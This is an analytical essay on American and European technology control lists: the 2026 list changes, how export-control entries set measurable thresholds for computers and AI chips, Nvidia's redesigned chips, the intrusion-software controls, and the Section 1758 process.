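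This explanation fits data centres well. The government is still interested in them, since the strategy also calls for more apprenticeships in AI infrastructure, and supercomputing for AI is still on the list. But private money cannot be the only reason, because companies also pay for most of the work on foundation models, which stayed on the list.

The removal of batteries looks more like a political decision. In 2024 they were one of ten subfields under "clean energy generation and storage". The current list keeps only nuclear energy and fusion, which now have their own area, and drops the other eight, including batteries, renewable generation, power grids and carbon management. An administration that favours nuclear power over renewables would make roughly this cut whatever the state of the market.

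The omission of gas turbine engines is even harder to attribute to weak relevance to security. They power most military aircraft, and the strategy describes air superiority as critical to winning wars. The engines had been on the list in some form since 2020. Perhaps the White House thought the technology too mature to count as emerging, or assumed that the Pentagon would support it anyway.

Engine makers remain subject to export controls even though engine technology is no longer on the list. BIS still counts pressure gain combustion, a way of getting more work from an engine's fuel, among the emerging technologies it controls under the 2018 law. Exporters of that technology face the same licensing question as before August 2026.

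### Artificial intelligence becomes "super intelligence"

BIS reproduces the 14 areas on the same page but changes the White House's "Artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy" to "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy". It does so because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order tells federal agencies to use the new term on their websites and in reports, letters and policy documents. The order does not apply to statutes.

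The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. The area on the BIS page therefore still covers what it covered in August. Agencies do not have to change documents they have already issued, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out, so the original strategy still has the old wording.

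Even so, the new name could mislead, because AI companies typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. A foreign supplier who saw only the BIS page might conclude that the United States had listed these future systems but not ordinary AI. Giella also found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy Departments, so anyone searching American documents on the subject now needs to try both.

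### A shorter list at the Pentagon

The Pentagon keeps its own list of critical technology areas, which a single official has the authority to change. The February 2022 list had 14 areas. In November 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, cut it to six, arguing that 14 priorities amounted to none. The six are applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying forces while an enemy tries to stop the supplies), quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy, and scaled hypersonics.

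The shorter list dropped the headings for microelectronics, space technology and advanced materials. The Pentagon could hardly do without any of them, and all three are on the White House list of August 2026. The shorter list makes more sense as a statement of where Michael wanted faster results than as a list of everything the Pentagon needs. "Scaled hypersonics", unlike "hypersonics" alone, gives programme managers the task of getting missiles into production in useful numbers, and in a few years someone can check whether they did.

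The cut was slightly less severe than it looks from the numbers, because "Quantum and battlefield information dominance" combines subjects that could easily be separate. Limiting a list's length often has this result. Still, Michael could remove an area without first persuading the people who worked on it, whereas a committee that needs consensus would have included those people or their colleagues.

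### The European route

The European Commission issued its list in October 2023 as a Recommendation, which is not binding, so it did not need the 27 member governments to approve every entry. It could not decide alone what those governments should do about the risks, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state.

It settled on ten areas:

- advanced semiconductors
- artificial intelligence
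- quantum technologies
- biotechnologies
- advanced connectivity, navigation and digital technologies
- advanced sensing
- space and propulsion
- energy technologies
- robotics and autonomous systems
- advanced materials, manufacturing and recycling

The Commission considered a technology transformative if it could bring large gains in performance or radical change across an economy. Its military criterion, which it called civil-military fusion, covered dual-use technologies that someone might use to undermine peace and security. The human-rights criterion has no counterpart in the American standard, and it can bring in technologies that a defence ministry might ignore, such as facial recognition.

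Even with these criteria, the list still covers most of advanced industry. The energy area ranges from nuclear fusion to batteries, and the AI area includes high-performance and cloud computing as well as computer vision and language processing. The list has no separate entry for foundation models, although the Commission published it almost a year after ChatGPT's release.

The Commission did, however, give four areas priority. It asked member states to join it in assessing the risks of semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies by the end of 2023, and left the other six areas for later discussion. This gave 27 governments only three months to assess four large subjects. The assessments were to cover whether sensitive technology could leak to hostile states and how vulnerable the EU was in each area.

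The Commission and the member states have not published the results, so outsiders have to infer them from later policy. In January 2025 the Commission asked member states to review investments that EU companies make abroad in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies. These three also appear in the new EU law on screening foreign investment. The 2025 request left out biotechnology, although the Commission had included it when it first discussed such reviews a year earlier. The risk assessment may have been reassuring about biotechnology, or industry or a few governments may have objected to including it, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing the assessment.

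The Commission intended the list to change as technology did, but the ten areas appear to be the same as in 2023, even though later policies have concentrated on three of them. Combining a broad public list with much narrower measures may be a practical way to work with 27 governments, but it makes the list a poor guide to what the EU will restrict.

### Whether a broad list does any harm

Officials can reasonably defend broad lists, because an unnecessary entry adds only a line of text if it has no legal consequences. The National Science and Technology Council warned in 2022 and 2024 against treating the list as a priority list for policy or funding. The gas turbine case also supports this defence, since removing the area from the list changed no export rule.

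Despite the warning, people read more into the list. In 2020 lawyers were already telling clients that the first edition might foreshadow regulation, in a briefing called *White House Strategy on Critical and Emerging Technologies Previews Regulation*. When the second edition appeared, the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Shining Some Light on CFIUS's Black Box* treated it as a clue to what the American committee on foreign investment (CFIUS) looks for. This was reasonable because the 2020 strategy had promised to bring appropriate parts of the listed technologies under export controls. But subfields such as "data processing and analysis techniques" were so broad that many companies could wonder whether the list covered them.

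Breadth also makes the list less useful inside government. Suppose an official in 2024 had money for either a battery project or a project on new materials. The list included both, so the official could cite it to support whichever one they already preferred. It also could not help the official turn down a weak proposal, because most proposals fit somewhere on it.

The 2026 strategy deals with part of this problem outside the list. In its advice on partnerships with companies at the early and middle stages of development, the White House names AI, quantum, nuclear energy, biotechnology and space. For later stages, it wants agencies to rely more on private industry, and suggests communications, sensing, manufacturing, future computing and navigation as possible examples. This barely ranks the areas, especially as the strategy also names 12 of the 14 as key to success on the battlefield. But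 budget officials can apply an instruction about who should pay at what stage, and the agencies can keep a list on which they all agree.

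## Writing an entry that an exporter can apply

A heading that 18 agencies can agree on is of little use to an exporter, who has to know before shipping whether a product is on the list. A court also has to be able to reach the same answer later. "Semiconductors and microelectronics", one of the 14 areas on the current CET list, taken literally covers solar panels as well as the processors that train AI models. Narrowing it to "advanced semiconductors" would not help much, because a chip that is advanced this year will be ordinary in five years, and engineers may reasonably disagree about whether it is advanced today.

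A control entry names an object, a measurable property and a threshold instead of describing a technology with an adjective. It usually also needs a few defined terms for things that are hard to measure, such as spare parts and know-how.

### A transistor entry, piece by piece

The American entry for certain microwave transistors, 3A001.b.3.f, is short enough to examine part by part. These transistors amplify radio signals at very high frequencies, and engineers use them in radars and jammers as well as in telephone networks. The entry dates from May 2019, and BIS counts it as its first multilateral control under Section 1758, the part of the 2018 law that ordered the search for emerging technologies.

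In the code, 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. In place of the A, D would mean software and E would mean technology. The entry, in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (2026), the government's online text of the regulations, covers any discrete transistor "rated for operation" with a peak saturated power output of more than five watts at all frequencies above 8.5 and up to 31.8 gigahertz, unless an earlier line already covers it.

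"Discrete" means that the transistor is a separate component, not part of a larger circuit. A note adds that the entry covers bare chips as well as packaged ones, and that it includes transistors that some people call power amplifiers. Without this note, a seller might avoid the entry by changing the label.

The phrase "rated for operation" lets the exporter use the maker's data sheet instead of testing each piece. Makers use different names for peak saturated power output, so a technical note lists the alternatives, such as "peak envelope power output". Because makers write the data sheets, they could understate a product's power to avoid controls. But a company that rated a six-watt transistor at 4.9 watts would also have to sell it as a weaker product.

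The older lines apply to a transistor that exceeds a power limit at any frequency within a band. The limit is 15 watts between 8.5 and 12 gigahertz, 40 watts between 12 and 16, and 7 watts between 16 and 31.8. A transistor that gives six watts across the whole range stays under all three limits, although its versatility could make it more useful in a jammer than a stronger transistor with a narrow band. According to the Federal Register (2019), older devices worked in limited frequency ranges, while new ones cover wider bands at higher power. The 2019 line therefore sets a lower limit for transistors that exceed it at "all" frequencies from 8.5 to 31.8 gigahertz. It still doesn't cover a six-watt transistor that works only from 9 to 20 gigahertz.

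Even this very numerical entry depends partly on how the transistors will be used. Transistors for civil telecommunications need a licence for fewer destinations than the same transistors for a radar. Shipments worth up to $3,000 can also qualify for an exception.

### "Specially designed" and "required"

Numbers work less well for parts. Nobody could list every bracket and housing in a controlled machine, so many entries add the parts "specially designed" for it. The American definition first covers any part for use in a controlled item, then releases certain groups, including ordinary screws and washers, and parts equivalent to those in an uncontrolled product already in production. A standard bolt therefore stays uncontrolled even if someone fits it to a missile. BIS has also settled some cases by name. For example, a note to the firearms entry releases scope mounts and iron sights.

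Similarly, "required" limits the control on technology to the knowledge peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. A textbook on making transistors would help someone build the six-watt model, but the control covers only the knowledge that gets a factory from under five watts to over five. The hardware threshold therefore also determines which know-how is controlled. If BIS raised the threshold to ten watts, some process knowledge would come off the list along with the six-watt model.

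Both terms require judgement, and companies sometimes need a lawyer as well as an engineer to apply them. The list's layout also makes it harder to apply. Double quotation marks show that a term is defined elsewhere in the regulations, but the introduction to the list warns that a term without them may be defined there too.

### How ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit

The threshold for computers repeatedly went out of date within a year or two. From the early 1990s the United States rated computers by their calculated speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). McLoughlin and Fergusson's 2006 briefing for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, reports that in 1992 the Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS, and that by 2004 most new desktop computers managed between 6,000 and 12,000.

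From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. Officials sorted countries into four tiers, and the 50 in Tier 3 faced the tightest limits short of a near-embargo. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel, according to testimony published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2000).

| Date | Level above which an export needed a licence | Where it applied |
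|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Exports in general |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Exports in general |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
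| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | Tier 3 |
| 2016 | A higher level in weighted teraflops | Tier 3 |

Between January 1996 and March 2002 the civilian limit for Tier 3 rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months. When the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) raised the limit in 2001, only three months after the previous increase, it cited "rapid technological advances in computing capability" (*Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, 2001).

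The 2002 figure appears to have been based on a particular product. McLoughlin and Fergusson reported that Intel's new Itanium chip scored 6,500 MTOPS and that a popular server with 32 of them scored 190,000, exactly the new limit. There is a case for setting a limit by what buyers can get elsewhere, but it leaves out what a hostile military could do with the machine. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO noted that the official justification had concentrated on availability, and it called for a more thorough analysis.

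The limit also applied to one machine at a time, a problem that raising or lowering the number would not have fixed. By the late 1990s, a laboratory could link many ordinary computers into a cluster and get results comparable to a supercomputer's on some problems. GAO's earlier *Export Controls* judged the system ineffective because a country could buy computers below the limit and combine them.

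BIS replaced the measure in April 2006, after Wassenaar members had agreed on a new one, and explained why in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for video and sound. This could make an ordinary machine seem up to twice as capable at scientific work as it was. The formula also underrated vector computers, specialised machines that apply one instruction to many numbers at once and that mattered more for weapons research.

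The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long. It multiplies the speed by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for others, which roughly reflects how the two kinds compared in practice. With a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops, a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a non-vector machine above 2.5 trillion.

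This formula described the machines better, but the limit still had to be raised as chips improved. BIS expected a chip with a score of 0.0384 to be in production by the end of 2007, and a computer with 20 of those would already have exceeded the limit. Wassenaar members agreed on a higher limit in 2015, which BIS adopted in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

The conversion also turned up some forgotten thresholds, which is a risk when the same quantity appears in several places. A separate anti-terrorism control still started at six MTOPS, about the performance of the Intel 386, a 1985 processor. BIS converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops and kept it. Another clause, on how officials process licence applications, still contained a limit of 500 MTOPS that BIS admitted it had "repeatedly overlooked".

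### Measuring an AI chip

The 2006 measure would have been a poor guide to AI chips. BIS had removed operations on shorter numbers from its formula because they overstated the power of home computers, but AI relies on those operations. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions need 64-bit numbers, while neural networks can use much less precise ones, which chips can process far faster. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, performs up to 19.5 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers and 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

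In October 2022 BIS therefore introduced a new entry, 3A090, and a different way of counting. The current text calls the result total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers in bits

The legal formula is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. A MacTOPS is a trillion multiply-and-add steps per second, and each step counts as two operations. Data sheets normally include the factor of two already, so an exporter can take the advertised speed and multiply it by the bit length:

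- A100: 312 × 16 = 4,992
- H100: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H100 succeeded the A100, and the H20 is a later model for the Chinese market. *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data centre company Introl, gives the same score of 15,832 for the H200, which combines the H100's processor with more memory.

Multiplying by bit length makes it harder to lower the score by choosing which speed to report. At 8 bits the A100 is twice as fast as at 16, but the numbers are half as long, so the score is again 4,992. If the results differ, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises doubled speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but BIS ignores those. An exporter who used the largest advertised speed would get a score twice as high as the legal one.

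### The redesigned chips

Under the 2022 entry, a chip needed a licence for China if it reached a score of 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition had a sound technical basis, because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly send each other intermediate results, and slow links leave the processors idle.

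But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by selling chips that failed one. About a month after the rule, it offered the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the H100's links in the same way to make the H800. Both chips did the arithmetic for AI work as fast as the originals.

| Chip | TPP | TPP per square millimetre | Link speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 entry? | Under the 2023 entry? |
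|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Good engineers could work around the slower links. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it had trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s, and described software that kept the processors busy while data moved between them. Exporters could apply the 2022 entry with complete confidence, but it still allowed the export of chips that could train a leading model.

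BIS responded a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to the National Law Review, the new rule removed link speed as a test, which made the A800 and H800 subject to the controls. It also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the processor's area in square millimetres.

The density threshold covers a redesign that nobody had yet tried. Suppose a company cut the A100 into two equal chips. Each would have a score of 2,496, far below 4,800, and a customer could buy twice as many. But each would also have half the area, so its density would still be 6.0. Since 2023 the entry's upper tier has included chips with a density of at least 5.92 and a score of at least 1,600, so both halves would need licences.

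Nvidia's next answer was the H20. Its processor is as large as the H100's but only 15% as fast, so a buyer pays for a lot of unused silicon. A lower tier in the 2023 entry covers chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's score is 32 points too low for the first pair, and its density is 0.3 too low for the second. Such narrow margins suggest that Nvidia designed the chip to fall just outside the rule.

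This time Nvidia had to give up far more performance in the redesign, which suggests that the second entry measured something closer to what BIS cared about. But the entry still did not measure memory. When a trained model answers a question, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and reading speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 reads its memory at four terabytes per second, faster than the H100, so it was rather good for running models even though it was weak for training them.

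The US government halted sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025), although the chip had not changed.

### The limits in late 2026

The performance limits of 2023 are still in force. For chips meant for data centres they are:

- **Upper tier:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
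- **Lower tier:** a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

A chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls under the entry only if it scores 4,800 or more. This excludes most consumer products, but some are still covered, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games that scores about 5,300. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. "Marketed" is also an odd test for a technical entry, because a company could change a chip's legal status just by advertising it differently.

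Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule on remote computing lists no change to these limits, but the rule did add destinations. Exporters already needed licences for countries of concern such as China and Russia, and they now generally need them for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil too. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these five countries likely places for buyers to divert chips. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

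BIS applies further limits when deciding whether to grant the licence. Until January 2026, an application to send chips from the upper tier to China faced a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a score below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The licensing policy therefore includes a limit on memory bandwidth, which the control entry does not have for processors. The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X scores 20,800 by Introl's calculation, so it only just qualifies. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000 and still faces a presumption of denial.

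An applicant whose chip meets the two limits must also show that American customers will not wait longer for their chips. Shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Such testing is possible only because the rule uses numbers, since a laboratory can measure memory bandwidth but could not certify that a chip is not "advanced".

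Even when an entry gives exact numbers, people decide what crosses the border. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Yet Kessler told Congress in July that exports had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also granting import licences case by case. When the first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, most of each company's US allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

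Factories that make chips for other companies may not know how fast a customer's design will run, so BIS tells them to presume that an advanced processor belongs in the upper tier unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this is by transistor count, which a factory can estimate from the chip's area and manufacturing process. Fewer than 30 billion is generally enough, although the November rule narrowed this route for designers in some countries. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the ceiling rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. A rising ceiling is a sensible answer to the trouble with computers in the 1990s, but the text has no figure for 2028.

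### Intrusion software, an entry without a number

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added controls connected with "intrusion software". Companies such as Gamma Group and Hacking Team had sold spying programs to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents, and several members wanted to require a licence for such sales. Because no processing speed or power rating separates a spying program from any other, the drafters had to describe what the software does.

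The definition of intrusion software covered software designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside. This describes spyware fairly well, but it also fits the test code that a security researcher writes to prove that a flaw in a web browser is real.

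The drafters had seen part of this problem. They did not control intrusion software itself, only the systems for creating, delivering and operating it and the technology for developing it. But a detailed explanation of how to exploit a flaw is arguably technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher might therefore need a licence before emailing one to a foreign software maker so it could fix the flaw. Under the rule on deemed exports, a company with engineers of several nationalities might need a licence to discuss a flaw in its own office. Getting a licence may take weeks, and attackers can start using a flaw within hours.

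BIS proposed an American version in May 2015. Security companies and researchers sent in hundreds of comments, most of them hostile, and the agency agreed to start again. Japan's version of the rules caused actual harm. That autumn, HP was unsure how to comply with them and withdrew from a Tokyo contest that paid researchers to find flaws in mobile phones so that manufacturers could fix them.

A spyware company could not have escaped this definition as Nvidia escaped the 2022 chip entry, because the definition set no number to stay below, and a program that no longer avoided detection or defeated protections would have been useless to its customers. But closing that escape created uncertainty for thousands of people whom nobody had meant to control. A precise entry spares them, but how easily exporters can design around it depends on how closely the measure tracks the danger. Nvidia gave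 up little that mattered when it slowed the links on the A800, but had to give up 85% of the H100's arithmetic performance to make the H20. This is a reason to put more effort into choosing the measure before settling for broad wording, although it is hard to think of any measure that would have worked for intrusion software.

The Wassenaar states amended the entry in December 2017 to exempt technology exchanged to report and repair a flaw or to respond to an attack. The United States adopted the controls in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement, and added a licence exception for much ordinary security work. The exemption depends on who receives the information and why. The same explanation of a flaw is exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker for repair, but may need a licence when the researcher sells it to a broker abroad.

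## Putting a new technology under export control

Before officials draft a control-list entry, someone has to notice the technology, judge that it is worth restricting and find out who else sells it. In 2018 the US Congress made this work a permanent duty under Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act. Most of the controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security attributes to Section 1758 concern chemicals and toxins, while quantum computers and AI chips were added to the US list through other processes.

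### How Section 1758 works

The law (reproduced on FindLaw) requires the president to run an ongoing process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, among others, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies". These must be essential to national security and not already covered by the main existing controls. The law does not list any technologies or define "emerging" or "foundational".

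The agencies have to consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and how well a control would limit its spread. They must also give the public a chance to comment. BIS then decides how strict to make the control, but it must at least require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo, which include China. In urgent cases BIS can begin by telling a single company that it needs a licence.

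After that, the State Department has to propose the technology to the relevant export control regime, one of four groups of states that agree on common control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement deals with conventional arms and most dual-use items, and the Australia Group with chemical and biological weapons. The other two cover nuclear and missile technology. If the regime has not added the technology within three years, American officials decide whether the United States should keep controlling it alone.

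Peptide synthesizers went through almost every step of the export control process. A peptide is a short chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Several dozen small peptides are sold as medicines, but some toxins are also peptides. A machine that assembles peptides automatically could let someone make a toxin without extracting it from a living organism.

*Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, a presentation by BIS division heads Gonzalez and Koren, describes how officials examine such a candidate. A steering committee chaired by BIS expects every member agency to nominate technologies. A smaller group then asks how mature each one is, what harm it could do, whether a control would be workable, who makes it at home and abroad, and whether partner countries would adopt the same control. The synthesizers were already on sale, and American firms made them, as did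 firms in Britain and Sweden. The United States controlled the toxins and the know-how for making them, but not the machines.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) asked for comments on controlling peptide-making machines in September 2022. It proposed a rule in April 2023 (National Law Review, *BIS Issues Proposed Rule for Section 1758 Technology Export Controls*, 2023) and issued the final one in December 2024. The rule covers machines that are at least partly automated and can make a millimole or more of a peptide, which is about a gram for a chain of ten amino acids.

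The process took 27 months, which is slow for a machine that anyone could already buy. But by the end the Australia Group had agreed to the control, so the British and Swedish makers could not simply take over the American firms' customers. The EU added the machines to its own list in November 2025.

### Fourteen categories and two adjectives

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started with a much wider search. Three months after the law took effect, its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 categories in which the bureau hoped to find technologies worth controlling. They included AI, quantum technology and hypersonics, but also "functional textiles" and "smart dust" (clouds of tiny sensors). BIS gave the public 30 days to comment on questions including how to define an emerging technology.

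BIS proposed no control on any of the categories, so the list was in effect a list of priorities. BIS also promised not to extend its authority to fundamental research, the kind that scientists intend to publish. That promise excluded much of the work in several of the categories from control from the start.

A second notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020), covered foundational technologies and had no list of categories. Its examples included chipmaking equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems, many of which already needed a licence for military buyers in some countries. It also suggested looking at what foreign buyers had tried to obtain illegally, because smuggling may show that a country depends on an American product. This is a more promising approach than asking experts what might matter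 in ten years, although it only works for technologies that buyers already want to obtain illegally.

By May 2022 BIS had identified 38 emerging technologies and no foundational ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction*. A commission that advises Congress on China had already accused the agency of failing to carry out its legal responsibilities.

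The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then stopped distinguishing between emerging and foundational technologies, announcing the change in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal to control four toxins that marine organisms produce. The toxins occur in nature, so they are hardly emerging, but new ways of making and purifying them arguably are. The same problem arises in industry, where one company may be improving a technology that its competitors are still trying to develop. BIS admitted that sorting technologies into the two groups had sometimes delayed controls. The choice of label had no legal consequences, so the agency did not have to make it. BIS now calls all of them "Section 1758 technologies".

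Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that foundational technologies would now escape control. He recalled that Congress had dropped a plan to let CFIUS review American joint ventures abroad in exchange for a duty to control these technologies. His fear was partly justified. In October 2022 BIS imposed broad controls on chipmaking equipment, which it had cited in 2020 as an example of foundational technology, but it has never classed them as Section 1758 controls.

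### What the 46 controls cover

BIS's public tally of its Section 1758 controls lists 46 that a regime has agreed to and one that the United States imposed alone.

| What the multilateral controls cover | Number | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor chemicals, from which someone could make chemical weapons | 24 | Australia Group |
| Marine toxins | 4 | Australia Group |
| Biological equipment and software, including peptide synthesizers | 3 | Australia Group |
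| Electronics and the means of making them | 6 | Wassenaar |
| Encryption, surveillance and recovery from electromagnetic attack | 4 | Wassenaar |
| Spacecraft and engines | 3 | Wassenaar |
| Underwater acoustics and machine tools | 2 | Wassenaar |

Chemicals and toxins make up 28 of the 46 controls, or 61%. A single rule in June 2020 added all 24 precursor chemicals. Counting each group of substances as one control would reduce the total to 20. The counts are also a poor measure of importance. One of the six electronics entries, which covers software for designing the most advanced chips, probably matters more to the computer industry than all the chemicals combined.

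AI does not appear among the 46. Quantum technology appears only indirectly, through encryption meant to withstand a quantum computer. The one unilateral control, on software for training AI to analyse maps and satellite images, expired in January 2023 after the Wassenaar states failed to agree on it.

A chemical is much easier to list than an AI technique because it has a name and a formula, and a laboratory can identify it. The process therefore favours substances, even if nobody intends it to. Australia Group members could also add substances to their existing list of precursors and toxins, whereas a new entry for AI would have required them to agree on what they were describing.

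The tally may also give Section 1758 too much credit. The Wassenaar states agreed on the first five controls in December 2018, less than four months after the president signed the law. Such agreements often take years, so members had probably been discussing these items before the law existed. The law calls for identifying a technology, controlling it and then taking it to a regime, but here the regime seems to have come first.

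The process for marine toxins followed the intended order more closely. In May 2022, BIS proposed unilateral controls on them and said it would use the comments in a proposal to the Australia Group that July. The final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023), came eight months after the May proposal.

The lack of AI entries is not in itself evidence of failure. Officials applying the three factors in good faith could have concluded that controlling some AI technique would hurt American laboratories without stopping anyone else. But BIS does not publish the candidates it has rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee rejected a technology or never considered it.

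### The controls of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) took a faster route with quantum computers. Its September rule added 18 entries to the Commerce Control List and revised nine more. Some entries cover quantum computers and the chips, amplifiers and testing equipment that work at extremely low temperatures. Others cover chipmaking tools, metal 3D printers, coatings for very hot engine parts, and electron microscopes that could help someone copy a chip's design.

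BIS includes none of these items in its tally, yet in the rule it cites Section 1758 when it promises that the United States will propose them to the relevant regime. That duty applies to technologies identified under Section 1758.

The explanation may be procedural. Section 1758 requires officials to give the public a chance to comment, but another part of the same law exempts export rules from the usual duty to consult the public first. BIS used this exemption, and the rule took effect on 6 September, with the public given 60 days afterwards to comment. If the rule had moved as slowly as the peptide rule, foreign buyers of quantum computers would have had more than two years' warning.

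The AI chip entry of October 2022 is also missing from the tally of 46 controls. BIS made its most important decisions on computing outside the process that Congress had designed for such technologies. As a result, the tally gives the impression that American policy concentrated on chemical weapons and almost ignored computing, when the opposite is closer to the truth.

The 2024 rule surprised much of the public, but other governments knew about it in advance. BIS said the rule came out of extensive discussions with international partners. It gave the new entries codes with 9 as the third character, as in 4A906, to show that some partners apply the same control although no regime has adopted it. Exporters need a licence for every destination, but an exception covers countries with equivalent controls. Where the exception doesn't apply, BIS expects to approve exports to most Wassenaar members,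 refuse them to countries such as China and Russia, and decide the rest case by case.

The exception gives other governments a reason to copy the American text. A Japanese laboratory, for example, can receive controlled American equipment without a licence once Japan has an equivalent control on that item. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted eleven countries that qualified for the exception for at least some of the 24 technologies it covered. Nine were in Europe, and the others were Japan and Australia.

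### How one member can block the others

The United States had to work this way because the Wassenaar Arrangement could no longer adopt such controls. Its 42 members include most large makers of advanced technology apart from China and Taiwan. A member proposes a change to the common list, national experts work on the wording, and the members adopt the changes they all agree on at an annual meeting in Vienna. The decisions are politically binding, as the WTO explains, so each state still has to put them into its own law.

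Russia and Ukraine are both members of the Arrangement. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed additions to the lists of the regimes it belongs to, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that researches arms and arms control. The other members cannot expel Russia because the Arrangement has no expulsion procedure, and creating one would require a unanimous vote, including Russia's.

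The American tally shows the effect. Its last four Wassenaar entries date from August 2022, when BIS carried out decisions that the members had made in 2021. Every later addition comes from the Australia Group, the only regime Russia does not belong to.

In 2021 the Wassenaar states, including Russia, agreed to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors, the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel through which the current flows, which makes very small chips more efficient. The Wassenaar states have not agreed to control the know-how for manufacturing them, but BIS added that know-how to its own controls in September 2024 under one of its new codes.

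Russia was one of several obstacles. The pandemic prevented annual meetings after 2019 until the one in December 2022, which is reported in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). Even in normal times, adding a technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS. The European Studies Unit (2024), a research group at the University of Liège, argues that quantum computing and surveillance software were also hard to define. Without a Russian veto, the members might have agreed on quantum computers sooner, but they would still have had to settle how many qubits to allow and with what error rate.

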